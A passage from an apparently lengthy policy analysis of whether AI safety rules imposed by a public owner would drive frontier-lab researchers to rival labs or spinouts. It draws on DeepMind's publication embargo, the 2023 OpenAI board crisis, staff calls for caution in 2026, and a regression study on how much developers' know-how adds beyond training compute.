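The researchers who left in 2026 were less inclined to look for a better lab, perhaps because they no longer believed there was one. Four people are weak evidence for that, even with the other resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic that Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that February. Their complaints still matter to a public owner, because a stricter rule could cause some researchers to leave but might persuade people like Robinson or Benton to stay.

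### Pay, shares and the freedom to do research

Many more researchers move for money. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that offers of that size were for a small number of senior positions. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan in 2026 also mentioned that Meta and Microsoft recruited aggressively with cash-heavy offers.

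OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares not yet listed on a stock exchange, which Axios noted might rise more in value than shares in public companies. The prospect of that gain attracts people before a listing and gives existing staff a reason to stay until they can sell. Afterwards, some will be rich enough to leave. If a company imposed a safety rule soon after listing, the departures that followed could look like a reaction to the rule when the listing had caused many of them.

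Axios also listed access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders would use their power responsibly. A researcher may weigh these together, so even someone who truthfully names money as their main reason for leaving might have stayed if not for a safety rule.

A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected an AI research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also cited a Financial Times report that DeepMind had, within a year, reassigned most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, some of them to work related to Gemini. Commercial restrictions on research can evidently frustrate people, which is some evidence that safety restrictions would too.

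### DeepMind's publication embargo

The closest thing to a test of such restrictions is a secrecy rule at DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

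Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's declining ability to attract and keep staff had coincided with the tighter rules. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made the lab less attractive to people who cared about research. This is plausible because many scientists build their reputations through papers. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that researchers had already left Google over earlier publishing restrictions, but does not give a number.

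Zeki's figures cannot show that the embargo caused the later losses. Nolan gave DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures for only two dates, the first nearly two years before the embargo was reported, so most of the fall in the ratio could have come before the embargo began. Even if the whole fall came afterwards, it could have had other causes, because DeepMind was also reorganising around Gemini while richer offers and fast-growing rivals were drawing people away.

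Many of DeepMind's leavers went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which publish little about how they train their best models. This is a reason to doubt that the embargo was the main cause, because someone who mainly wanted to publish would more naturally have chosen a university or a more open company. But a researcher might have concluded that if DeepMind was going to be secretive anyway, they would rather work at a secretive lab that paid better.

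A better test would compare DeepMind researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues whose papers did not, before and after the embargo began. If departures rose much more in the first group, the embargo would be a likelier cause. Zeki found that DeepMind was losing ground in language models and gaining in robotics and machine learning for science. The embargo could explain this pattern, but it could also have arisen because rivals were competing hardest for language-model specialists and DeepMind was choosing to expand in the other fields.

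If the embargo did drive people out, it worked against its own purpose, because a researcher who leaves during the six months still knows the unpublished results. The law may restrict what the next employer can do with them.

### How much of this is leakage?

Safety rules caused very few of the documented moves. DeepMind's embargo was meant to protect secrets, and the people who resigned over weak safety wanted more rules.

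Character.AI is the closest example, but it fits only partly. Google's AI principles were a company policy that its managers could interpret or relax, so Google was not strictly a constrained developer, and safety was only part of the reason for its refusal. The only documented leakage from safety rules since 2020 is therefore this partial case, which involved two founders and the colleagues who followed them. The true amount is probably higher because people have reasons to keep quiet about such motives, but nothing suggests that it is more than a small part of the movement between labs.

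We can infer little from this about what would happen under a strict rule, because past rules have been mild. Google let De Freitas and Shazeer continue their research and blocked only the launch. DeepMind's embargo delayed some papers by six months. According to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model around the start of October 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving a launch does not prevent anyone from working on the next model. The twelve-month delay at the invented company Alder would stop the research itself.

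A strict rule may also drive out disproportionately more researchers than a mild one. Suppose 200 researchers work on a project, and each will leave if a rule is worse for them than changing jobs. A six-month wait to publish might make two of them leave, while a one-year ban on the work might make 60 leave. The two departures would not be enough to predict the 60. Leaving has also become easier for well-known researchers because investors now readily fund their new labs.

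Fewer researchers might also leave if a public owner imposed the same safety rule on every large lab. De Freitas and Shazeer left a company whose caution few competitors shared. Under a common rule, researchers would have fewer places to continue the work, and most could not raise the money for a new company. Some researchers who worry about safety might stay because of the rule.

Managers' choices add a further bias. Pichai's appeal to De Freitas and Shazeer shows that executives try to prevent resignations, and they probably also consider the risk of resignations when deciding how strict to make a rule. If so, labs have so far adopted mostly rules that their researchers were willing to accept. A public owner concerned mainly with safety might impose rules that a lab's managers would have avoided for fear of losing staff.

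## Can staff overturn an owner's decision by threatening to leave?

A safety rule can lose much of its effect before anyone changes jobs if managers soften it to avoid losing staff. Suppose Alder's managers tell the public fund that a twelve-month delay would drive out 60 of the project's 200 researchers, while a six-month delay would drive out only ten. The fund settles for six months. Someone counting departures would find ten and might think the rule was largely intact, even though the delay had been halved. The rule now prevents less risky work inside the project, but this isn't leakage, because shortening the delay hasn't moved any of that work outside the rule's reach.

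Staff usually bargain this way in private. The best-known exception came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was over who should run the company, not over a particular safety rule. But the board's job was to keep OpenAI to its mission even when that cost investors money, and a public owner would have a similar aim.

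Many of the details became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claims, so it does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

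### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Tasha McCauley, a director, testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and could veto a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, but it had no seat on the board.

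The other directors who voted against Altman were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly supplied much of it. On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

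The directors told Altman of their decision at noon on Friday and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had learned of it only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, in a phone call from Murati, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. The directors removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of others. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

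By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking on the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, or some $32 million for each of about 770 employees. That would match their pay and their unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay long enough.

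On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who had taken Altman's side, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. They said they stood by their decision to fire Altman. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

In a letter, employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 750 people signed within days, with Murati's name first, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati had told Altman that sending the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But early on Monday morning she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, had signed.

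The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. But Altman accepted an investigation and did not regain his own board seat until March 2024. Microsoft, which had no vote, helped to screen the new directors. Nadella testified at trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but said the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported.

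### A safety check or a botched dismissal?

On one reading, the staff defeated a safety check. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them, and she and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for its safety board to review a new model. Directors can't enforce a rule requiring safety reviews if they can't find out whether the reviews took place.

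Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, along with the safety team that Jan Leike had co-led, though the old board might not have prevented either closure.

The other reading is that the staff rejected a badly explained decision that had little to do with product safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, found that the board had acted within its discretion but that its decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman. They moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect to destabilise the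 company.

WilmerHale reported to a committee of the new board, which had reason to want the matter closed. But several people with different interests described the episode in similar terms. Murati said in her deposition that her concerns about Altman had been "completely management related". In an email to colleagues that weekend, Scott attributed the firing to Sutskever's growing disagreements with Altman "over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Toner confirmed that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, according to Field and Lopatto. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Sutskever still defended his vote but criticised his fellow directors for rushing.

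Both readings can be partly right. The board was not stopping a model or an experiment, so the letter is poor evidence that employees would have fought a rule that stopped one. Their letter complained about "the process" of the dismissal, and the directors never gave them a safety argument to accept or reject. But an owner needs the power to replace managers who evade its safety rules, and the staff made that power useless within five days.

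### Why the directors had to take the threat seriously

Microsoft had the money and computing power to put 770 people to work, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in an interview at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and he explained at the trial that "below" meant computing power and "above" meant products such as its Copilot assistant. He testified that Microsoft would still have its position in the technology if OpenAI collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

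The staff could therefore have kept working with OpenAI's technology, unlike Birch's founders, who could not keep working with Alder's. Microsoft would have needed the directors' consent for a licence-and-hire deal, but OpenAI had already granted it the licence years earlier. Microsoft only needed to hire the staff, and the directors could not stop them from leaving.

Nadella said hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he made the offer because he feared a situation where "all these people leave and they go to our competition". Murati had the same fear and asked him for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. If Microsoft had not made the offer, other employers would probably have hired many of the staff, though perhaps not all of them together.

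The number of signatures also mattered, because an engineer who resigned alone would have given up unvested shares and probably changed nothing. Once most colleagues had signed, staying looked like the riskier choice, since OpenAI would be worth little without its researchers. Some people may have signed because everyone around them had. Signing also risked much less than leaving, so the fact that 750 people signed does not mean that all of them would have gone to Microsoft. But the directors could find out only by letting the deadline pass, and by then it might have been too late to save the company.

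Employees' pay gave them another reason to want Altman back. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Unvested shares normally discourage people from leaving, but here they probably strengthened the threat, because Altman's dismissal endangered the shares' value and Microsoft was ready to replace whatever employees lost by moving. California also does not enforce non-compete clauses against employees, so the staff could have started at Microsoft at once.

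### Would it work against a public owner?

A fund that owned half of Alder and nothing else could face the same threat. It might be better prepared than OpenAI's four directors, who had not expected a revolt, and it could explain its reasons in advance. But it would have more money at stake. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could consider letting the business fail if they thought the mission required it. A fund holding shares for the public would lose half of any value a walkout destroyed, and politicians would have to defend the loss.

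Hiring a whole lab has become more expensive since 2023. WIRED put the value of OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion in May 2026, about ten times the valuation in the 2023 share sale. If the value of unvested shares has grown at a similar rate, few companies could afford to match them for the entire staff. But a rival could still hire the 50 people who matter most to a delayed project, and an owner might give in to them almost as quickly as to 750 staff.

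If every large employer had to delay the same research, Microsoft could offer Alder's researchers money and computers, but not permission to continue it. The researchers would also have less reason to fear for the value of their shares, since competitors covered by the rule would not be pulling ahead. They could still join a new company or one abroad. Discovery Loop's first funding round of $1.2 billion was among the largest for a recent spinout, but it was about 5 percent of what Microsoft expected to spend on OpenAI's staff. New companies could therefore take small groups more easily than an entire lab. All 200 researchers could also resign without new jobs, but they would bear the losses themselves.

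A common rule would not, however, protect a decision like the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive. If the fund's directors helped to dismiss Alder's chief executive, every other large lab could lawfully hire the chief executive and the staff, even if they all obeyed the same limits on research. Owning half of those labs might not help the fund much, because the Sanders bill forbids it to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct. A public owner could therefore more easily enforce a research limit that applied everywhere than replace the managers of one popular company.

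### Staff who want stricter rules

In 2026 many researchers used their influence to ask for more caution. In July, staff at the largest AI companies urged the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported that their supporters included vice-presidents at Meta and Google. They were asking for something like a common rule for all labs, so that no lab would fall behind by being careful.

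Pressure from staff seems to have won some concessions at OpenAI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped bring about the policy change. An OpenAI investor said AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

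OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi also found that executives were responding to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so OpenAI might have backed the bills even without pressure from staff. That pressure probably sped up the change, but no one outside the company can tell by how much.

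By November the argument had moved on to the models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither company attributed these steps to staff pressure, and both continued to train more powerful systems, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) pointed out.

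Cautious researchers would find it harder to overturn a decision by threatening to leave than Altman's supporters did. In 2023 the staff agreed on a single demand that the directors could meet in a day, and the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft. In 2026 the staff disagreed about whether to restrict releases or stop training. Someone who wants a project to stop achieves little by resigning if the lab can carry on without them, and their absence may leave the remaining team less careful. A mass resignation by people the lab could not replace would achieve more, but neither Curi nor Mills reported that one was being planned.

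Employers can also dismiss people who press for caution. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees who worked on safety, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They denied acting outside their jobs or the company's norms, and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and urged their former colleagues to hold the company to its mission. They also repeated "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the phrase employees had posted in 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

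## How much does a departing researcher's knowledge help the next employer?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab can probably save the next employer months of work, but cannot make up for a severe shortage of computing power. How much the researcher helps depends on what they know and what the new employer already has.

### What researchers carry and what they leave behind

All researchers leave with general skills, such as writing training code or finding the fault when a training run goes wrong. Many people outside the frontier labs have these skills, so an employer can usually find them elsewhere. Experience with the largest models is much scarcer. A Brookings commentary cited a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though it added that the number had grown.

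A training recipe specifies the mix of data, the model's internal design, the order of the training stages and the settings for each. People who worked on a recipe can remember much of it and may need little computing power to try it again. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original experiments for about half of them needed no more computation than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Checking that an improvement still works in a large model can take far more computation.

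Researchers also know what their former lab tried without success, which is called negative know-how. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to build the automated experiments at Alder, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. A team that tests them in random order needs 21 weeks on average to find the right one. If a recruit remembers ten of the failures, the team can skip those and needs 11 weeks on average.

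Papers rarely report failed experiments, so Barnett could not count knowledge of what fails. But the catalogue suggests that this knowledge is becoming more valuable. Excluding improvements that needed almost no computation, the computation used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. The cost of the experiments therefore roughly doubled every year, and so did the saving from skipping one that would have failed.

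Judgement about which experiments to run is harder to put into words. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which of about 300 internal projects get computing power, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Someone who had taken part in several rounds of those decisions would know which projects were chosen. They would also have seen which kinds of early results tend to hold up in larger models, and could use that at a new employer to judge ideas OpenAI never considered.

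A team that moves together also keeps its working habits. Axios noted that research programmes depend on trust and on people working together for long periods, so the old employer may lose more than what each person contributed separately. The new employer's gain is hard to estimate because nobody has measured how much faster an established AI team works than equally good researchers who are new to each other.

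Departing researchers leave behind the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), the data, the code and the computers. Trade-secret law may also limit how they use what they remember. Before Alder's former researchers could pick up where they had stopped, Birch would have to supply data, write new code, and either train a new model or adapt one that another developer had released.

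### How much of a model's performance comes from know-how?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of developers' better methods from the effect of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

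Their regression has this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect is progress shared across the field, which lets later models do better with the same compute. The developer effect is how much better one company's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. The model effect is the part of a model's performance that compute, period and developer don't explain.

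This form lets Mertens and colleagues express a developer's advantage as extra compute. They divide the developer effect by 0.79 and raise 10 to the power of the result. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 means it used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 gives a factor of 60.5.

Those factors look large, but they mattered much less at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues divided the improvement as follows:

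| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's developer effect compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Differences between the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, enough to account for the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. OpenAI's advantage over Meta was equivalent to only a little more than a doubling of compute.

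Even that advantage is uncertain. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost as large as their developer effects, so the study does not show that these labs were more efficient than small developers. Yet their researchers are among the ones competitors most want to hire. The compute figures for many closed models are also estimates by outsiders, but when Mertens and colleagues left those models out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

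Developer effects mattered more among smaller models. By the end of the period, a major developer could reach a score of about 15 percent with one fiftieth of the compute needed in early 2023. Proprietary methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the saving. If dangerous work needs only a modest model, departures could therefore undermine a rule against that work more easily than a limit on the largest training runs.

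The developer effect is an upper bound on the efficiency that departing researchers take with them, because it also includes the company's datasets, engineering systems and teacher models, whose outputs are used to train other models. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the major developers' models, the one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th, after allowing for the developer and the release period. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes, but it suggests that access to a company's know-how does not guarantee an efficient model.

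However, the bound covers only efficiency. Some people know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and others can persuade investors to pay for the chips. Both skills make a larger training run possible, but in the regression the result would appear as an effect of compute.

The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use to answer. When they added ten reasoning models to the analysis, compute remained the largest source of frontier progress but explained less of it. Leading developers have since turned to reasoning models, so know-how may now matter more than the study's main estimate suggests.

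### What know-how could add to a smaller lab

Suppose a frontier model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, and a new lab's model has one fiftieth of the compute but is otherwise identical. Under the regression, the new model's log-odds of a correct answer are 0.79 × log₁₀(50), or 1.342, lower than the frontier model's. If the lab then hires people whose know-how makes its compute three times as effective, its model's log-odds rise by 0.79 × log₁₀(3), or 0.377.

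| Lab | Effective compute | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 1 | 1.386 | 80% |
| New lab | 1/50 | 0.044 | 51% |
| New lab with the recruits | 3/50 | 0.421 | 60% |

The recruits add nine points, but the new lab is still 20 points behind. To catch up, they would have to make its compute fifty times as effective.

The result depends on the coefficient for compute. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models of major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that figure, the new lab would score 64 percent without the recruits and 69 percent with them. The compute shortage and the recruits would both make less difference to its score.

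Know-how multiplies what an employer can achieve with its compute, so the same person is worth more to a richer company. A threefold gain in efficiency gives a lab spending $1 billion on a training run the result of a $3 billion run, while a start-up spending $20 million gets the result of a $60 million run. This is one reason large companies can justify such high pay.

This is partly reassuring for a public fund that held half of every large lab. A researcher would add most to frontier performance at another large lab, where the fund would still have votes, and least at a spinout, where it would have none. But a test score is a poor measure of how dangerous an experiment is. Alder's delayed project might need only a modest model and many small experiments, which Birch could perhaps run with a fiftieth of Alder's compute.

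### Meta's recruits and computers

Meta's 2025 hiring drive combined well-paid recruits with enormous computing power. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, cited reports of pay packages worth hundreds of millions and sometimes billions of dollars. The recruits included Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, and Daniel Gross, the former chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Meta put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge of its effort to build superintelligence.

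The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said the company had rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and could now match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta credited changes to the model's design, optimisation method and data selection. It inferred the saving from a series of small models, so the saving may differ in very large ones.

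Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, according to *Life After Llama*. An improved version, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third in September, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October a larger model, Muse Wonder Full, tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

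Part of the tenfold saving in compute probably came from better methods across the field, not from the recruits. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. Llama 4 Maverick was a year old when Muse Spark appeared, so progress across the field could account for about a threefold saving. That leaves a little more than threefold for everything Meta did differently, including work by people who were already there.

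Meta changed more than its research staff. According to Fortune (2026), a separate unit worked alongside Wang's group to build a "data engine" for improving the models. Llama 4 Maverick may have been unusually inefficient, which would make any successor look good. Muse Wonder also had far more computing power. Meta said in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it had trained the model at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, and attributed some of the model's strength on unfamiliar tasks to a larger base model.

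To isolate the recruits' contribution, researchers would need to know how Meta would have done with the same computers and its old staff, and Meta has published too little about its methods for outsiders to estimate that well. The recruits probably helped, since the company rebuilt its methods soon after hiring them, but a threefold gain from their know-how seems closer to the top of the range this case supports than to the middle.

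Meta's rebuilding took nine months, less than Alder's twelve-month delay, so an employer as rich as Meta might turn recruits' knowledge into a competitive model before such a delay had ended. Birch would find that much harder, because Meta already had thousands of engineers, large datasets and some of the world's biggest data centres. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, according to Axios, but the remaining staff could keep using what they had learned from them.

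### Thinking Machines Lab's smaller models

Thinking Machines Lab had an exceptionally experienced team but much less compute. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, lost Tulloch to Meta later that year, and lost three more members of its founding team to OpenAI in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman reported that at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving that week.

The company still released its first model, Inkling, that July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had taken less than nine months to develop from scratch. Work must have begun after mid-October, so the three who returned to OpenAI could have contributed for about three months at most. Outsiders can't tell how much of their knowledge went into the model, or how much better it would have been if they had stayed.

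Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the pretraining compute. The model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, a small unit of text, image or sound, and it learned from 45 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb that Mertens and colleagues used is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just above the level at which the Sanders bill would count a model towards its AI services category, and about 1/360 of the estimate for GPT-4.5 in Mertens and colleagues' data. Both figures are rough, and the one for Inkling leaves out later training stages.

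Thinking Machines said that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but it did well on some tasks. When people compared web applications that different models had built, Inkling scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, three points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and further below Anthropic's newest models.

Thinking Machines' smaller models have been more impressive for their size. Two weeks after Inkling, the company released Inkling-Small, which it said performed comparably with about a quarter as many parameters (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). In November, Inkling 2 Mini led all open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). These results fit the finding that know-how matters more among small models.

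Meta still had the stronger models that month. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported a score of 31 on the Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44. Muse Ember is the fairer comparison with a small model because Meta built it to be cheap to run, and its score of 36 was only five points higher.

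The gap between the two companies cannot isolate the effect of compute or of know-how. Thinking Machines was building a model for customers to adapt and may have accepted lower benchmark performance as a result. It was also a new company without Meta's data or engineering systems. Its shortage of compute may also have led staff to leave, which makes the effects of compute and know-how especially hard to separate. Kahn and Goldman listed limited access to chips among the likely reasons that new labs lose staff, along with lower cash pay and unclear business plans. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else.

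If researchers tend to move to employers with the most computing power, large labs will often regain the know-how that departing staff took to spinouts, which limits what spinouts can do at the frontier.

### Knowledge that travels without people

Inkling's developers used a public training method and another lab's model as well as what they had learned at OpenAI. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, they trained Inkling's largest components with Muon, a publicly available method for adjusting a model's parameters. They then trained it on other models' outputs, a technique called distillation, before starting reinforcement learning. One of those models was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, as Axios also reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

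Moonshot released Kimi K2.5's weights so that others could study and build on the model, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Thinking Machines could therefore learn from a rival's finished model without hiring any of Moonshot's staff.

Publication probably spreads more knowledge than any of the other channels. Barnett listed 17 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of them, and the other 12 came from other organisations' published work. This count overstates publication's share, because a list built from papers cannot include methods that developers kept secret.

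Papers, open weights and distillation each leave out knowledge that a former employee may be able to supply. A paper may explain a successful method but seldom lists the failures that preceded it. Open weights give a developer a working model without showing how to train it. Distillation can copy a model's answers but doesn't show why its makers chose one training method over another. Staff moves therefore probably matter most for recent, secret work of the kind an owner might want to delay.

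No study has measured how much knowledge travels by each route. Mertens and colleagues took the persistent differences between developers as a sign that proprietary methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But if Alder's method were already in a published paper, retaining all eight researchers would do little to keep it from Birch.

### What changes when AI does more of the research?

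Faster research could make a researcher's know-how lose its value sooner. Suppose a researcher leaves with methods that are three times as efficient as the new employer's. The advantage lasts a year if methods available to everyone improve threefold a year, and a little under six months if they improve tenfold a year.

There are signs of such an acceleration. In November 2026 METR, which Joe Benton and Josh Engels had joined, analysed OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* reports that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could conceivably bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

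Those figures come from one company, and they do not separate better methods from more compute or show how much of the work AI did. If methods improved a great deal, a recipe that someone took from OpenAI in January 2026 may have been well out of date by December. That would help OpenAI more than a public owner, because a recipe that is old by OpenAI's standards might still be enough for an experiment the public owner wanted to stop.

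Automation could also move negative know-how from researchers' memories into company files. A scientist who had run 20 experiments by hand would remember nearly all the failures, but no employee of Discovery Loop is likely to remember most of its thousands of automated improvement loops. The results are presumably in the company's files, which a departing researcher has to leave behind.

Axios reported that some researchers think they have less and less time to earn high pay for their expertise, because AI may take over more of the work of improving models. That could be true of most researchers, while the few who design the automated systems, such as Mirendil's Harsh Mehta, could become more valuable.

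In the earlier leakage example, each researcher who left because of the rule would have had to account for about eleven researchers' worth of risky work to cancel the rule's effect. That would be much easier for someone who could set up hundreds of AI agents to run experiments, if the new employer had enough computing power and a capable model.

A new company can often rent both. Inkling is available to customers, and Thinking Machines has shown it doing a small piece of AI research. The company asked the model to retrain itself to avoid the letter "e", and the model wrote the training job, ran it and tested the result. This is far from automating a frontier lab, but a spinout could use much stronger models from the large developers. If Alder refused to sell to Birch, Birch's founders could buy access from one of Alder's competitors.

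## Do safety practices move with the people too?

Evidence since 2023 gives only limited support to the idea that researchers who change employers bring caution as well as capability. If they do, their moves add less risk than their know-how alone would suggest. For example, a researcher who can set up hundreds of AI agents may also know how to test them for dangerous behaviour. But safety practices have spread between labs mainly through published documents, promises to governments and laws. Staff bring the skill to apply these practices, and the new employer decides whether a bad test result stops any work.

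### How safety frameworks spread

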